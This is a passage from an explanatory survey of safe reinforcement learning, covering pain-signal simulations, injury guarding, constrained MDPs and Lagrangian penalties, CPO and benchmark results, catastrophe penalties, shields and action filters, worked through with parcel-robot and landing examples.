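A limit on kneeling reversed the main result. Real floor layers kneel for about 41% of the day. When Maass imposed roughly that limit on every simulated worker, those with the signal and memory lasted a year less than those without, and 44% of them lost working time. The limit was already protecting everyone's knees, so the extra caution mostly did harm. Maass objects that real workers may kneel so little because kneeling hurts, in which case the limit lets simulated workers without the signal benefit from other people's pain. Parents give a child with CIP much the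 same benefit by teaching rules, which is a good reason to use such rules where they exist.

### Why memory helped some machines and not others

Maass also simulated three kinds of machine. A care robot lifts patients until it loses its certification, and a rover drives until its parts wear out. The third is a fleet of machines, each with a hidden defect that makes one of eight kinds of work dangerous for it. Each incident makes further incidents more likely, and a machine's third incident ends its service. The table gives average working life, as an age for the floor layers and in months for the machines.

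| | No signal | Constant caution | Signal, little or no memory | Signal and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor layers | 55.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Care robot | 52 | 168 | 323 | 289 |
| Rover | 120 | 301 | 316 | 318 |
| Fleet | 75 | 86 | 76 | At least 100 |

The signal helped the care robot greatly, but adding memory then lost it 34 months and reduced its output. The robot has information on how much each activity loads each motor, so it can use strain in one motor to estimate the strain from activities it has never tried. It therefore doesn't treat untried activities as harmless, and it can choose the gentlest one without trying the others first, so memory only made it more cautious than it needed to be.

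The rover gained 196 months with the signal, and constant caution accounted for 181 of them. The rover's wear follows directly from the load, and the parts that wear fastest are nearly always the same from the first month on, so later readings add little.

In a simplified model, Maass proves that the signal is useless unless three conditions hold:

- **The individual can't predict the danger.** The rover's wear is predictable, so a fixed plan does most of the work.
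- **The danger is cheap to avoid.** In a version of the floor-laying simulation with sudden knee injuries, gentler work sometimes paid badly and could not meet a high output requirement. Protecting the knee then shortened careers by 5 to 10 years.
- **The danger is expensive to ignore.** In an early version of the rover, every policy finished its mission by month 79 of 960, so there was nothing left to preserve the rover for.

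Meeting all three conditions does not guarantee that the signal will help. The floor layers do not fit neatly, because Maass concedes that their world fails the third condition for a single worker. Only the fleet passed a check on all three, and Maass correctly predicted before building it that both signal and memory would matter there. Trained agents with both lost 15% of their machines, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without memory. Under the default training settings, however, the agents protected their machines less well than planned. The fleet was also designed to make damage easy to avoid, since its eight kinds of work were nearly interchangeable.

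The memory can be very simple. For each activity, the trained agents store the strongest signal they have felt and a safety score that rises with uneventful practice and fades without it. They avoid an activity when the signal outweighs the score. They keep no record of what happened or when.

An agent may not need a separate memory. When Maass trained the fleet with a different search method, agents without a separate memory avoided write-offs just as well as those with one. They could observe their previous action, so a machine that had switched to safe work could stay safe by repeating it.

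### Guarding an injury while it heals

How long an agent needs to remember damage depends on whether the damage heals. Worn cartilage barely recovers, so a record of what wore it remains useful for life. A sprained ankle heals, so the agent needs to remember the injury only long enough to protect the ankle while it recovers. An agent that keeps avoiding stairs after that limits itself for no benefit.

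Seymour, Crook and Chen argue in *Post-injury pain and behaviour* that lasting pain encourages an injured animal to rest and guard its wound. After the first sharp pain of a burn, for example, a person aches even at rest and often feels tired and low. Painkillers restore normal behaviour in injured laboratory rodents, which suggests that pain causes the resting. But a resting animal isn't finding food, so Seymour and colleagues expect long recoveries to benefit only animals that can go hungry for a while or have companions who help.

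*The Evolution of Pain* (Acerbi and Parisi, 2007) describes an early simulation in which organisms searched for food and occasionally suffered damage, which switched on a pain signal. The organisms evolved to rest, staying still in 90% of the steps in which they felt pain. In a second simulation, the signal began as mostly noise and evolved to become reliable within about 200 generations. The benefit of resting was built in, because organisms lost fitness for moving while damaged. Their problem was also easier than a real animal's, because a reliable pain signal switched off as soon as the damage healed.

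A person with a sore ankle has no such indicator. *Homeostasis after injury* (Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour, 2026) models someone who wants to fetch groceries but isn't sure whether an injury has healed. The agent keeps a probability *b* that it is still injured and updates it with each new observation. The model treats lasting pain as this belief, so a higher *b* means more pain. The agent can go out, rest, or probe the injury, for example by putting some weight on the leg.

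| Action | Payoff if injured | Payoff if healed |
|---|---|---|
| Go out | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |
| Probe | −4 | 0 |

At *b* = 0.5, going out is worth −150 on average and resting is worth 0. An agent that knew the truth could earn 100 either way. A probe lowers the payoff by only 2 on average, so several probes are worthwhile even though they may hurt. This gives a reason for the habit of pressing on a bruise or bending a sore back.

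### When guarding outlasts the injury

Mahajan and colleagues then gave the agent a fourth option, waiting, and raised the penalty for probing an injured part from 4 to 16. The agent then preferred to wait. Waiting doesn't hurt, but the observations it brings are so noisy that one probe provides about as much information as 36 of them. Although the injury had already healed in these runs, the agent's belief that it was injured faded slowly, and it more often ended up resting unnecessarily.

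Seymour and colleagues call this problem information restriction and suggest that it may help turn ordinary pain after an injury into chronic pain. An agent that fears a harmless place has a similar problem, but it can watch others walk there safely, whereas an agent with an injured ankle has to test the ankle itself by putting weight on it.

A wrong initial belief causes trouble even when probing carries only a small penalty. If the agent begins almost sure that a healed ankle is injured, the pain lasts longer. If it begins almost sure that an injured ankle is fine, it does more painful probing before it concludes that it should rest.

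The model explains how guarding could go wrong, but it isn't evidence that chronic pain starts this way. Its injuries neither heal nor get worse during an episode, and Mahajan and colleagues chose the payoffs rather arbitrarily and have not fitted the model to patients' behaviour. They suggest it might explain the puzzling observation that people with sciatica, a pain that runs down the leg, tend to recover better if they also have muscle weakness at first. Returning strength may give these people clear evidence of healing, which pain alone doesn't provide.

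Some experimental evidence suggests that lasting pain changes how people respond to threats against the sore part. In *Tonic pain modulates neural correlates of associative phasic pain memories*, Hewitt, Tong and colleagues (2026) used virtual reality to teach 26 volunteers that certain cues came before a shock to the left or right arm. They then stopped the shocks and squeezed one upper arm with a painful pressure cuff. The ongoing pain altered brain responses to the cues in a way that Hewitt and colleagues consider consistent with protecting the vulnerable side. The volunteers' hand positions did not change significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that they guarded the arm.

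Pain that suppressed all activity would also stop people from finding relief. In *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning* (Zhang, Mano and colleagues, 2018), 19 volunteers under continuous painful heat learned which button was more likely to bring brief cooling. They tended to rate the pain lower when they were more uncertain about when relief would come, and so had more to learn. The correlation was weak (about −0.18, *p* = 0.048), but it fits the idea that the brain reduces lasting pain when there is something useful to learn.

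*Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) extends the idea of an injury state to robots. The robot learns which sensor readings its familiar movements normally produce and treats unexpected readings as signs of a fault. A mechanic can replace a worn gear in the robot's leg, which rest would not fix. If the robot keeps sparing the leg after the repair, it may never collect the readings that would show the repair worked, so a sensible repair routine would make it test the leg under a light load.

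## How does a limit on expected cost differ from a penalty?

Pain and fear signals protect an agent by penalizing harmful actions, so someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. Designers often find it easier to say how much harm they will accept. For example, the owner of a delivery robot may not know how much reward to subtract when it scrapes a corridor wall, but may accept one scrape in every four trips. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets the owner set that limit directly.

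### The constrained problem

Eitan Altman set out the theory of CMDPs in a 1999 book. A CMDP adds two things to an ordinary MDP: a cost *c*ₜ at each step, kept apart from the reward *r*ₜ, and a limit *d*. Every policy π then has both an expected return and an expected total cost:

*R*(π) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

*C*(π) = E[*c*₀ + γ*c*₁ + γ²*c*₂ + …]

E stands for the average over everything random, including where the agent starts, how the world responds and which actions the policy picks by chance. A policy is feasible if it meets the limit *C*(π) ≤ *d*, and the problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest *R*(π). A designer can also set separate limits on several kinds of cost.

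Suppose a fast trip down the corridor earns the parcel robot a reward of 10 but scrapes the wall, at a cost of 1. A slow trip earns 4 and has a cost of 0. The average cost per trip may be at most 0.25. If the robot goes fast with probability *p*, its average reward is 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*, and its average cost is *p*. The best policy is therefore to go fast on a quarter of trips, chosen at random, for an average reward of 5.5.

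### A price that moves

The Lagrangian method is the general form of the self-driving car's adjustable fine. The software repeats a short loop, in which the Lagrange multiplier λ is the price per unit of cost:

1. The agent acts, and learns to maximise its reward minus λ times its cost.
2. The software measures the average cost.
3. If the cost is above the limit, the software raises λ. If the cost is below the limit, it lowers λ, though never below zero.

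Each update sets the penalty weight λ to max(0, λ + η(cost − *d*)), where *d* is the limit and the step size η determines how much the weight changes for a given gap between cost and limit. The table follows the parcel robot with a starting weight of 1 and a step size of 8, and assumes that the robot always picks the better option at the current weight. A fast trip exceeds the limit by 0.75 and raises the weight by 6, while a slow trip stays 0.25 under the limit and lowers the weight by 2.

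| Trip | Price | Fast is worth | Slow is worth | Choice | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 | Fast | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 | Slow | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Fast | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | −1 | 4 | Slow | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 4 | Slow | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 | Slow | 5 |

Trip 7 starts at a price of 5, as trip 3 did, so the same four prices keep repeating. In each cycle the robot goes fast once and slow three times, for an average reward of 5.5 and an average cost of 0.25. These are the best possible averages, even though the price never settles and the robot never holds the best policy. At any moment, its policy is either to always go fast or to always go slow.

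### Over budget during training

The Lagrangian method raises the penalty weight only after the agent has exceeded its cost limit, so some violations are part of how the method works. They can also come late in training. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used the method to train a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region. The robot kept roughly to its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Its cost then spiked, because the penalty weight that had been high enough before it could run was now too low. Starting with a very high weight does not solve this. A starting weight of 1,000 kept simpler robots within their limits but could greatly reduce their reward, and once the weight has fallen, a new skill can still push the agent over its limit.

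Achiam and colleagues proposed an alternative, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which predicts how a change to the policy would affect cost before making it. At each update, CPO collects data by running the current policy and estimates from it how small changes would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the largest predicted gain in reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. If the chosen change still appears to break the limit when checked against the data, CPO shrinks it. If no small change would meet the limit, CPO makes one aimed only at reducing cost. CPO also recalculates the weight on cost from scratch at every update, so the weight doesn't lag behind the agent's abilities.

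The predictions can be wrong, because a new policy takes the agent to states that the old one rarely visited. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the error for each update:

*C*(new policy) ≤ *d* + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest change to the policy that one update may make, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. ε depends on how much the new policy's choice of actions raises or lowers the expected future cost, in the state where that change is largest. If δ is 0.01, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, the formula allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing with these values. Smaller updates tighten the guarantee slowly, because δ must be four times smaller to halve the permitted excess.

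The proof also assumes that CPO solves each update exactly, which is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters. To leave a margin for error, Achiam and colleagues increased the cost by a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, much as intrinsic fear subtracts such an estimate from the learning target. With this margin, CPO kept costs close to the limit in their tests, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected.

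*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) redefines the distance between policies so that a single update can reach only safe ones, which is meant to guarantee that the agent stays within the limit throughout training. But the update has to start from a safe policy. According to *CSPO* (2026), the method also includes a recovery step for when the current policy is unsafe. This step is useful because the practical version relies on approximations, so an update may still produce an unsafe policy.

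CPO's guarantee likewise depends on a feasible starting policy, and knowing that a policy is feasible takes substantial knowledge of the world. Suppose the parcel robot knows that slow trips have zero cost and that no trip can have a cost above 1. It can then go fast on a quarter of its trips from the first day, and its expected cost can't exceed 0.25. If fast trips turn out to have an average cost of only 0.5, the robot can later go fast on half its trips and stay within 0.25.

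### What the benchmarks found

OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing such methods, in November 2019. Robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode and compared several methods on 18 tasks. The table shows each method's averages relative to an agent trained with PPO, a widely used learning method, and no limit.

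| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian price | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO earned much more reward than the Lagrangian method but exceeded the limit on almost every task. This contradicted the 2017 results, even though Achiam had worked on both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute the failures to approximation errors and infer that the new tasks were harder than the old ones. They had also left out the learned safety margin. The Lagrangian agents ended close to the limit but sacrificed a lot of performance. On tasks with a four-legged robot, their average reward was 0.0 on the same scale, although the robot moved well when trained without a limit.

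Ray and colleagues are particularly interested in agents with a memory or a model of the world as a way to make training itself safer, because agents without either must keep encountering harm to keep learning about it.

More recent methods still go over the limit while they learn. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with 500 million training steps per run. It again set the limit at 25, but did not include CPO. For four methods on the easiest level, it also measured how far the cost exceeded the limit over all of training.

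In one task, a simulated humanoid had to move forward without breaking a speed limit. All four methods met the cost limit by the end of training, but three exceeded it earlier. The worst was P3O, which increases a penalty whenever the agent exceeds the cost limit. Its excess cost, averaged over training, was larger than the limit itself. The fourth method, FOCOPS, stayed within the cost limit but barely learned the task.

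Every method noticeably exceeded the limit when a robot had to push a block or travel in a circle. No method exceeded it on two other tasks, but this is little evidence that the methods work, since even an agent trained without a limit finished within it.

One method, PPOPID, made some progress on the lag in the penalty weight by setting the weight with a PID controller, of the kind used in thermostats and cruise control. The controller takes into account the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing. On every task where PPOPID or the ordinary Lagrangian method exceeded the limit, PPOPID exceeded it by less. Even so, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Lagrangian methods are not a hard safety filter, and that physical systems often need further safeguards both in training and in use.

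### What an average lets through

A policy that always respects its limit may still occasionally cause a disaster, because the limit applies to the average cost. For example, one delivery robot might scrape the wall on a quarter of its trips, at a cost of 1 each time. Another might never scrape anything but knock a person down once in 4,000 trips, which the designer has assigned a cost of 1,000. Both robots have an average cost of 0.25 per trip, so a limit on expected cost that allows one also allows the other.

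| | Scrapes walls | Knocks people down |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per trip | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that a trip costs 100 or more | 0 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of trips | 1 | 25 |

Both robots meet a limit of 0.25 on the average cost. Ray and colleagues mention other kinds of limit that can distinguish them. A chance constraint caps the probability that the total cost reaches some level. A limit on conditional value at risk caps the average cost of the worst outcomes, shown in the last row of the table. A cap of 10 on that average would exclude the second robot.

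These limits are hard to apply because the agent has to estimate how often rare events happen. The second robot, for example, would probably show nothing unusual in its first thousand trips. Both kinds of limit also permit some disasters unless the designer sets the permitted level to zero.

An average can also hide differences between situations. Tomilin and colleagues' definition requires a policy to meet the limit from every starting state, but they check this by averaging over 128 test episodes. A robot could pass such a test even if it drove badly in narrow corridors, as long as it drove very safely in wide ones.

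### Can a fixed penalty do the same job?

Even if an adjustable penalty can hold the parcel robot to its limit, a fixed one can't reliably produce the mixture of fast and slow trips the owner wants. With a fixed penalty of λ per scrape, a fast trip is worth 10 − λ and a slow one 4. If λ is below 6, the robot always goes fast and scrapes the wall on every trip, which is four times the permitted rate. If λ is above 6, it always goes slow and never scrapes the wall, but it earns only 4 per trip when it could earn 5.5 within the limit. At exactly 6, fast and slow trips are both worth 4, so the robot has no reason to choose the owner's preferred mixture over any other.

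Achiam and colleagues saw a similar jump with their circling robot. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

We can still use the penalty to find the best achievable reward. Suppose the robot loses λ for each unit of cost above the limit and gains λ for each unit below it. If it always goes fast, its cost is 0.75 above the limit and it scores 10 − 0.75λ. If it always goes slow, its cost is 0.25 below the limit and it scores 4 + 0.25λ. The table gives the better of the two scores.

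| Price | Always fast | Always slow | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 4.75 | 7.75 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The best score can't fall below 5.5, because the robot can go fast a quarter of the time, which puts it exactly on the limit and earns 5.5 whatever the penalty weight. At a weight of 6, the best score is exactly 5.5. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest best score across all penalty weights and the best reward within the limit, and here it is zero.

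*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for any CMDP in which rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). This was not obvious, because policy search is a non-convex optimisation problem, and such problems don't usually have a zero gap.

The proof uses blends of policies. Each policy makes the agent spend certain fractions of its time in each state, taking each action. For any two policies, a third has fractions that are a blend of theirs, so its reward and cost are the same blend of theirs. If a graph of the best possible reward against the limit fell below the straight line between two of its points, the agent could do better by blending the policies at those points. The graph therefore never falls below such a line, which is enough to prove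 that the gap is zero.

For the parcel robot, the graph is the line 4 + 6*d*, up to a limit of 1. Its slope of 6 is the right penalty per unit of cost, since reward rises by 6 for each additional unit of cost permitted. In most tasks the graph should flatten as the limit loosens. Tomilin and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Lagrangian agents with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

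A fixed penalty works well if a single unmixed policy is best. If the parcel robot had a medium speed that earned 8 at an average cost of 0.25, medium would be the best choice at any penalty between about 2.7 and 16. A designer who guessed a penalty of 5 would then get the same behaviour as the limit produces. A fixed penalty falls short only when the best policy has to mix, and some designers would avoid mixing anyway. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post that explains several of Altman's results, notes that random choices raise questions of accountability in applications such as self-driving cars.

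Ruling out random choices would force the parcel robot to go slow on every trip if it had no medium speed. The post also shows that checking whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

One method tested by Tomilin and colleagues subtracts cost from reward. This fixed penalty kept agents within the limit on 88% of tasks at the easiest level, 38% at the middle level and 25% at the hardest. The Lagrangian method did so on 88%, 100% and 100%. The fixed penalty probably did worse because a penalty suited to a few hazards is too small when there are more, whereas the Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty. However, the Lagrangian agents earned the most reward of any safe method in only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and level.

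### Keeping the price after training

Engineers usually freeze a policy when training ends. That would be a mistake for the parcel robot, because its frozen policy would always go fast or always go slow, depending on which trip came last. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem also occurs outside toy examples. The same four researchers had earlier proved that the duality gap is zero, and this paper clarifies what that result provides. The Lagrangian method produces behaviour that is right on average over time, but none of the policies it passes through has to be right.

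In their example, a patrol robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at its base. With fixed weights on the regions, the robot either stays in one region permanently or goes to its base as often as it can. The only exception is when the weights are exactly balanced, in which case every policy scores equally well.

Their remedy is to add the price to the agent's state. During training, the agent learns the best behaviour for each of many different prices. When it is in use, the software keeps measuring costs and updating the price, and the agent responds to the current value. The parcel robot would learn to go fast when the price is below 6 and slow when it is above 6. The loop in the first table would then make it go fast on a quarter of its trips for as long as the robot was in use.

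The adjustable penalty weight rises when the agent's cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, so the weight shows roughly how far past costs have exceeded the limit. Because the weight can't go below zero, a robot that drives slowly for a year does not build up credit for scraping walls later.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost will meet the limit with probability 1 and that the average reward will be within η*B*²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size and *B* is the largest difference between the cost of one step and the limit. For the parcel robot, η is 8 and *B* is 0.75, so it loses at most 2.25 per trip on average, though the robot in the table loses nothing. A smaller step size gives a tighter guarantee but a slower reaction. The proof again requires that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, but nobody has to know in advance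 which one.

In simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs. In the two-region task, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues compared the new agent with an ordinary Lagrangian learner. After the penalty weight passed the switching point, the ordinary learner needed about 8,000 further rounds to change its behaviour because it had to relearn what to do, whereas an agent that has already practised at every weight can switch immediately. The weight kept rising during those rounds, and the ordinary learner's temporary violations were larger.

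*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests instead letting the penalty weight change much faster than the policy. In a simulation with two actions, the policy then settled on the correct mixture, though slowly and with some swings. When the penalty weight changed more slowly than the policy, as the post says it does in nearly all published methods of this type, the policy kept swinging between extremes.

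Either fix keeps the average cost within the limit. This is useful for harms like scraped walls, because careful driving next week can offset a few extra scrapes this week, but it can't offset a death.

### How large must the penalty for a catastrophe be?

If the designer wants an outcome never to happen, the limit on its expected cost is zero and the policy doesn't need to randomize. Any large enough fixed penalty should then work, but it is hard to know how large it must be.

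Suppose a shortcut gains the robot 1 and kills someone with probability 0.001. With a penalty of *P* for a death, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.001*P* on average, so the robot avoids it only if *P* is more than 1,000. If the probability is really 0.0001, *P* must be more than 10,000. As with falls on the landing, the right penalty depends on a risk that the designer may not know.

The robot could hardly learn the risk safely for itself. After a thousand trips along the shortcut, there is a 37% chance that nobody has died and the shortcut still looks safe. With a penalty of 1,100, slightly above the threshold, the shortcut is worth −0.1 on average, but the outcomes vary so much that the robot would need about 120,000 trips to estimate that average to within about 0.1. About 120 people would die during those trips. A much larger penalty would make the loss obvious sooner, but only after at least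 one death.

The Lagrangian method has the same problem. With a limit of zero, the measured cost is never below the limit, so the Lagrange multiplier can't fall, and it rises only when someone dies. If it starts at zero and goes up by 100 with each death, it passes 1,000 after the eleventh. The guarantees based on Slater's condition don't apply either, since no policy can have a cost below zero.

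Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes an agent as safe as it can be, whatever else it earns rewards for. Their answer is roughly

penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter / controllability.

The diameter is the longest average time the agent could take to finish its task, across all starting points and all policies that eventually finish. The diameter matters because an agent that loses a point at every step may enter a fatal state just to end the episode. The controllability is the smallest nonzero difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of finishing safely. In the shortcut example, rewards run from 0 to 1, the task takes one step, and avoiding the shortcut changes the probability of a safe finish by 0.001. The formula gives 1 × 1 / 0.001 = 1,000, the same threshold as before. If the robot could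 take up to 50 steps to finish, the formula would give 50,000.

The theorem also states that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour for every choice of rewards, which seems too strong. If the shortcut gained only 0.5, a penalty of 501 would already deter the robot. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is sufficient in the worst case.

Calculating the formula exactly requires a complete model of the environment, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues also give the agent a way to estimate the penalty as it learns. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has seen among its rewards and its own value estimates, and uses the difference as the penalty. This assumes that controllability is 1, which they say is true when the agent's actions have fully predictable results. In less predictable environments, they expect the penalty to grow as the agent enters unsafe states and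 its value estimates fall.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the estimated penalty in a modified Safety Gym task, where a robot had to reach a goal and any collision ended the episode. Agents trained with the penalty collided far less often than agents trained with CPO or a Lagrangian method, even though both of those had a cost limit of zero. The agents trained with the penalty also earned less reward and took long detours around hazards. This is good evidence that a well-chosen penalty can beat methods designed for limits when the aim is to avoid an outcome altogether. However, the estimated penalty treats every unsafe outcome as equally bad, so it cannot distinguish between breaking a vase and hitting a baby, to use their example. It also covers only outcomes that end the episode.

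The collisions in that task were common enough to learn from, but a one-in-a-thousand death is too rare. For the shortcut, the estimated penalty would start at about 1, because rewards there run from 0 to 1. With a penalty that small, even an agent that knows the exact risk would value the shortcut at almost 1. Its value estimates would therefore stay positive, the penalty would stay near 1, and the agent would keep taking the shortcut. To set the penalty at 1,000, someone has to tell the agent about the risk before it starts.

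## How do shields and action filters block harmful actions?

If a designer already knows that a shortcut can kill someone, an action filter, such as a shield, can block it, so the designer doesn't have to work out the right penalty for taking it. The filter has to block actions early, because many accidents become unavoidable well before they happen.

### Computing a shield for a landing

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before training starts, using a safety specification and an abstraction. The safety specification is a rule about what must never happen. They write it in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "next", so a rule can cover a sequence of events as well as a single state. The abstraction is a simplified model of the dynamics that matter for the rule. It must allow for everything the real world might do that is relevant to the rule, but can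 leave out the rest. For example, the abstraction for a shield that prevents a robot from falling downstairs must include the robot's position and speed, but can omit its reward.

Suppose a landing is a row of five cells, with stairs just beyond cell 5. A robot moves towards the stairs at a speed between 0 and 3. Each turn, it raises its speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it the same, then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. It must never go past cell 5.

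If the robot is in cell 2 at speed 2, accelerating makes a fall unavoidable. The robot moves to cell 5, which is still on the landing, but it is now moving at speed 3. Even if it brakes on the next turn, it will move two more cells and fall.

The program finds such traps by working backwards. The first pass marks every state in which all actions immediately take the robot over the edge. These are speed 2 in cell 5, and speed 3 in cells 4 and 5. The second pass marks any state in which every action leads either over the edge or to a marked state. This adds speed 3 in cell 3, because braking there takes the robot to cell 5 at speed 2. A third pass adds nothing, so the program stops.

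| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 3 | Safe | Safe | Lost (second pass) | Lost (first pass) | Lost (first pass) |
| Speed 2 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Lost (first pass) |
| Speed 0 or 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Alshiekh and colleagues describe this calculation as a game between the agent and its environment, and call the safe states the winning region. The shield allows every action that keeps the agent in the winning region whatever the environment does. In cell 2 at speed 2, the robot may brake or keep its speed, but not accelerate. Every safe state has at least one allowed action, so the shield never leaves the robot without a move. The shield also interferes as little as the model allows, because it blocks an action only if, in the model, that action could lead to breaking the rule.

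A less certain model produces a stricter shield. If the floor might be wet, and a moving robot sometimes slides one cell too far, the program must assume that the robot will slide at the worst moment. Speed 3 is then unsafe in every cell, and speed 2 is unsafe in cells 4 and 5. In cell 2 at speed 2, the shield now allows the robot only to brake.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so the shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second. In a driving simulation, the car with a shield never crashed, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of training.

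### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts filters by how they handle an unsafe action. The table shows what each kind does when the robot on the dry landing is in cell 2 at speed 2 and would otherwise accelerate to 3.

| Method | How it works | New speed |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The agent can choose only from the safe actions | 1 or 2, as the agent prefers |
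| Replacement | The filter substitutes a random safe action or the output of a fallback controller | 1, if the fallback is to brake |
| Projection | The filter substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one | 2 |

Masking requires computing the whole set of safe actions at every step, which can take too long in a complex situation. Replacing unsafe actions with those of a fallback controller requires only a check on the proposed action and a controller known to be safe. Projection changes the proposed action least, but it requires a measure of distance between actions, which is obvious for speeds but not for actions like "weld" and "lift".

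Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and all of them kept the system safe. Replacement is simple to build and earned the most reward on average across five learning algorithms, but two stabilisation tasks are too few to show that it is generally best. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a version of replacement in which the agent ranks several actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. This gives the agent some of the choice that masking would.

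### Barrier functions for continuous motion

A program can list every state of a five-cell landing, but not every position and speed of a real robot. A control barrier function replaces the list with a formula. The designer chooses a function *h* that is zero or more in the states the robot should stay in and negative elsewhere. The filter then allows an action only if the next state *s*′ satisfies

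*h*(*s*′) ≥ (1 − α) *h*(*s*),

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. If *h* starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. With *h* as the distance to the stairs and α at 0.1, a robot 2 metres away may come at most 20 centimetres closer in the next step. At 50 centimetres, it may come only 5 centimetres closer. The filter usually works by projection, choosing the allowed action nearest to the proposed one.

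The designer must choose *h* so that some action always satisfies the inequality. Plain distance fails this test, because a fast robot can't slow down enough in one step. A better choice subtracts the distance the robot needs to stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*),

where *d* is the distance to the stairs, *v* the speed and *b* the braking rate. At 2 metres per second, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop, so *h* is 0.5 when it is 1.5 metres from the stairs. Full braking leaves *h* unchanged, so the robot always has at least one allowed action. But if the floor is wet and the true braking rate is lower than *b*, the filter will act too late.

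### Filters that learn what is dangerous

A filter can also learn the effects of actions from data. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a "safety layer" to the agent's policy. It keeps a measured quantity, such as the temperature in a data centre, below a limit *C*. A small neural network takes the current state and estimates *g*, a list of how much each part of the action will change the quantity. If the current value is *c* and the agent proposes action *a*, the predicted next value is *c* + *g*·*a*. The layer then executes

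*a* − λ*g*, with λ = max(0, (*c* + *g*·*a* − *C*)/(*g*·*g*)).

This is the smallest change that brings the prediction back to the limit. Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees and the limit is 25. One unit of computing load adds 2 degrees and one unit of cooling removes 1. The agent proposes one unit of load and no cooling, which would raise the temperature to 26. Then λ is 1/5, and the layer changes the action to 0.6 units of load and 0.2 units of cooling, which gives a predicted temperature of 25. The formula assumes that only one limit restricts the action at a time.

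Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on two tasks with a simulated ball and two with a simulated spaceship. In ten runs of each task, the agent never broke a limit during the evaluation episodes. Agents that were instead penalised for going near the walls broke the limits in a large share of episodes, however wide the penalised zone was. The comparison leaves out the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that trained the network, which could end in a violation. Dalal and colleagues say that in a real plant, a cautious backup system would take over at that point.

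The layer checks only one step ahead, so it would let the robot accelerate into cell 5. Dalal and colleagues compensate by setting the limit slightly inside the real boundary, and they intend the method for systems in which a single correction can usually restore safety. A one-cell margin would not protect the robot on the landing, because from cell 1 at speed 2 it could still accelerate into cell 4, which the tighter limit allows, and then be unable to stop.

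*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a "safety critic" to estimate the probability that the agent will eventually break a constraint, giving less weight to later violations. When the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes control and steers the agent towards lower risk. The critic resembles the fear model in intrinsic fear, but it mainly triggers an override instead of lowering the reward.

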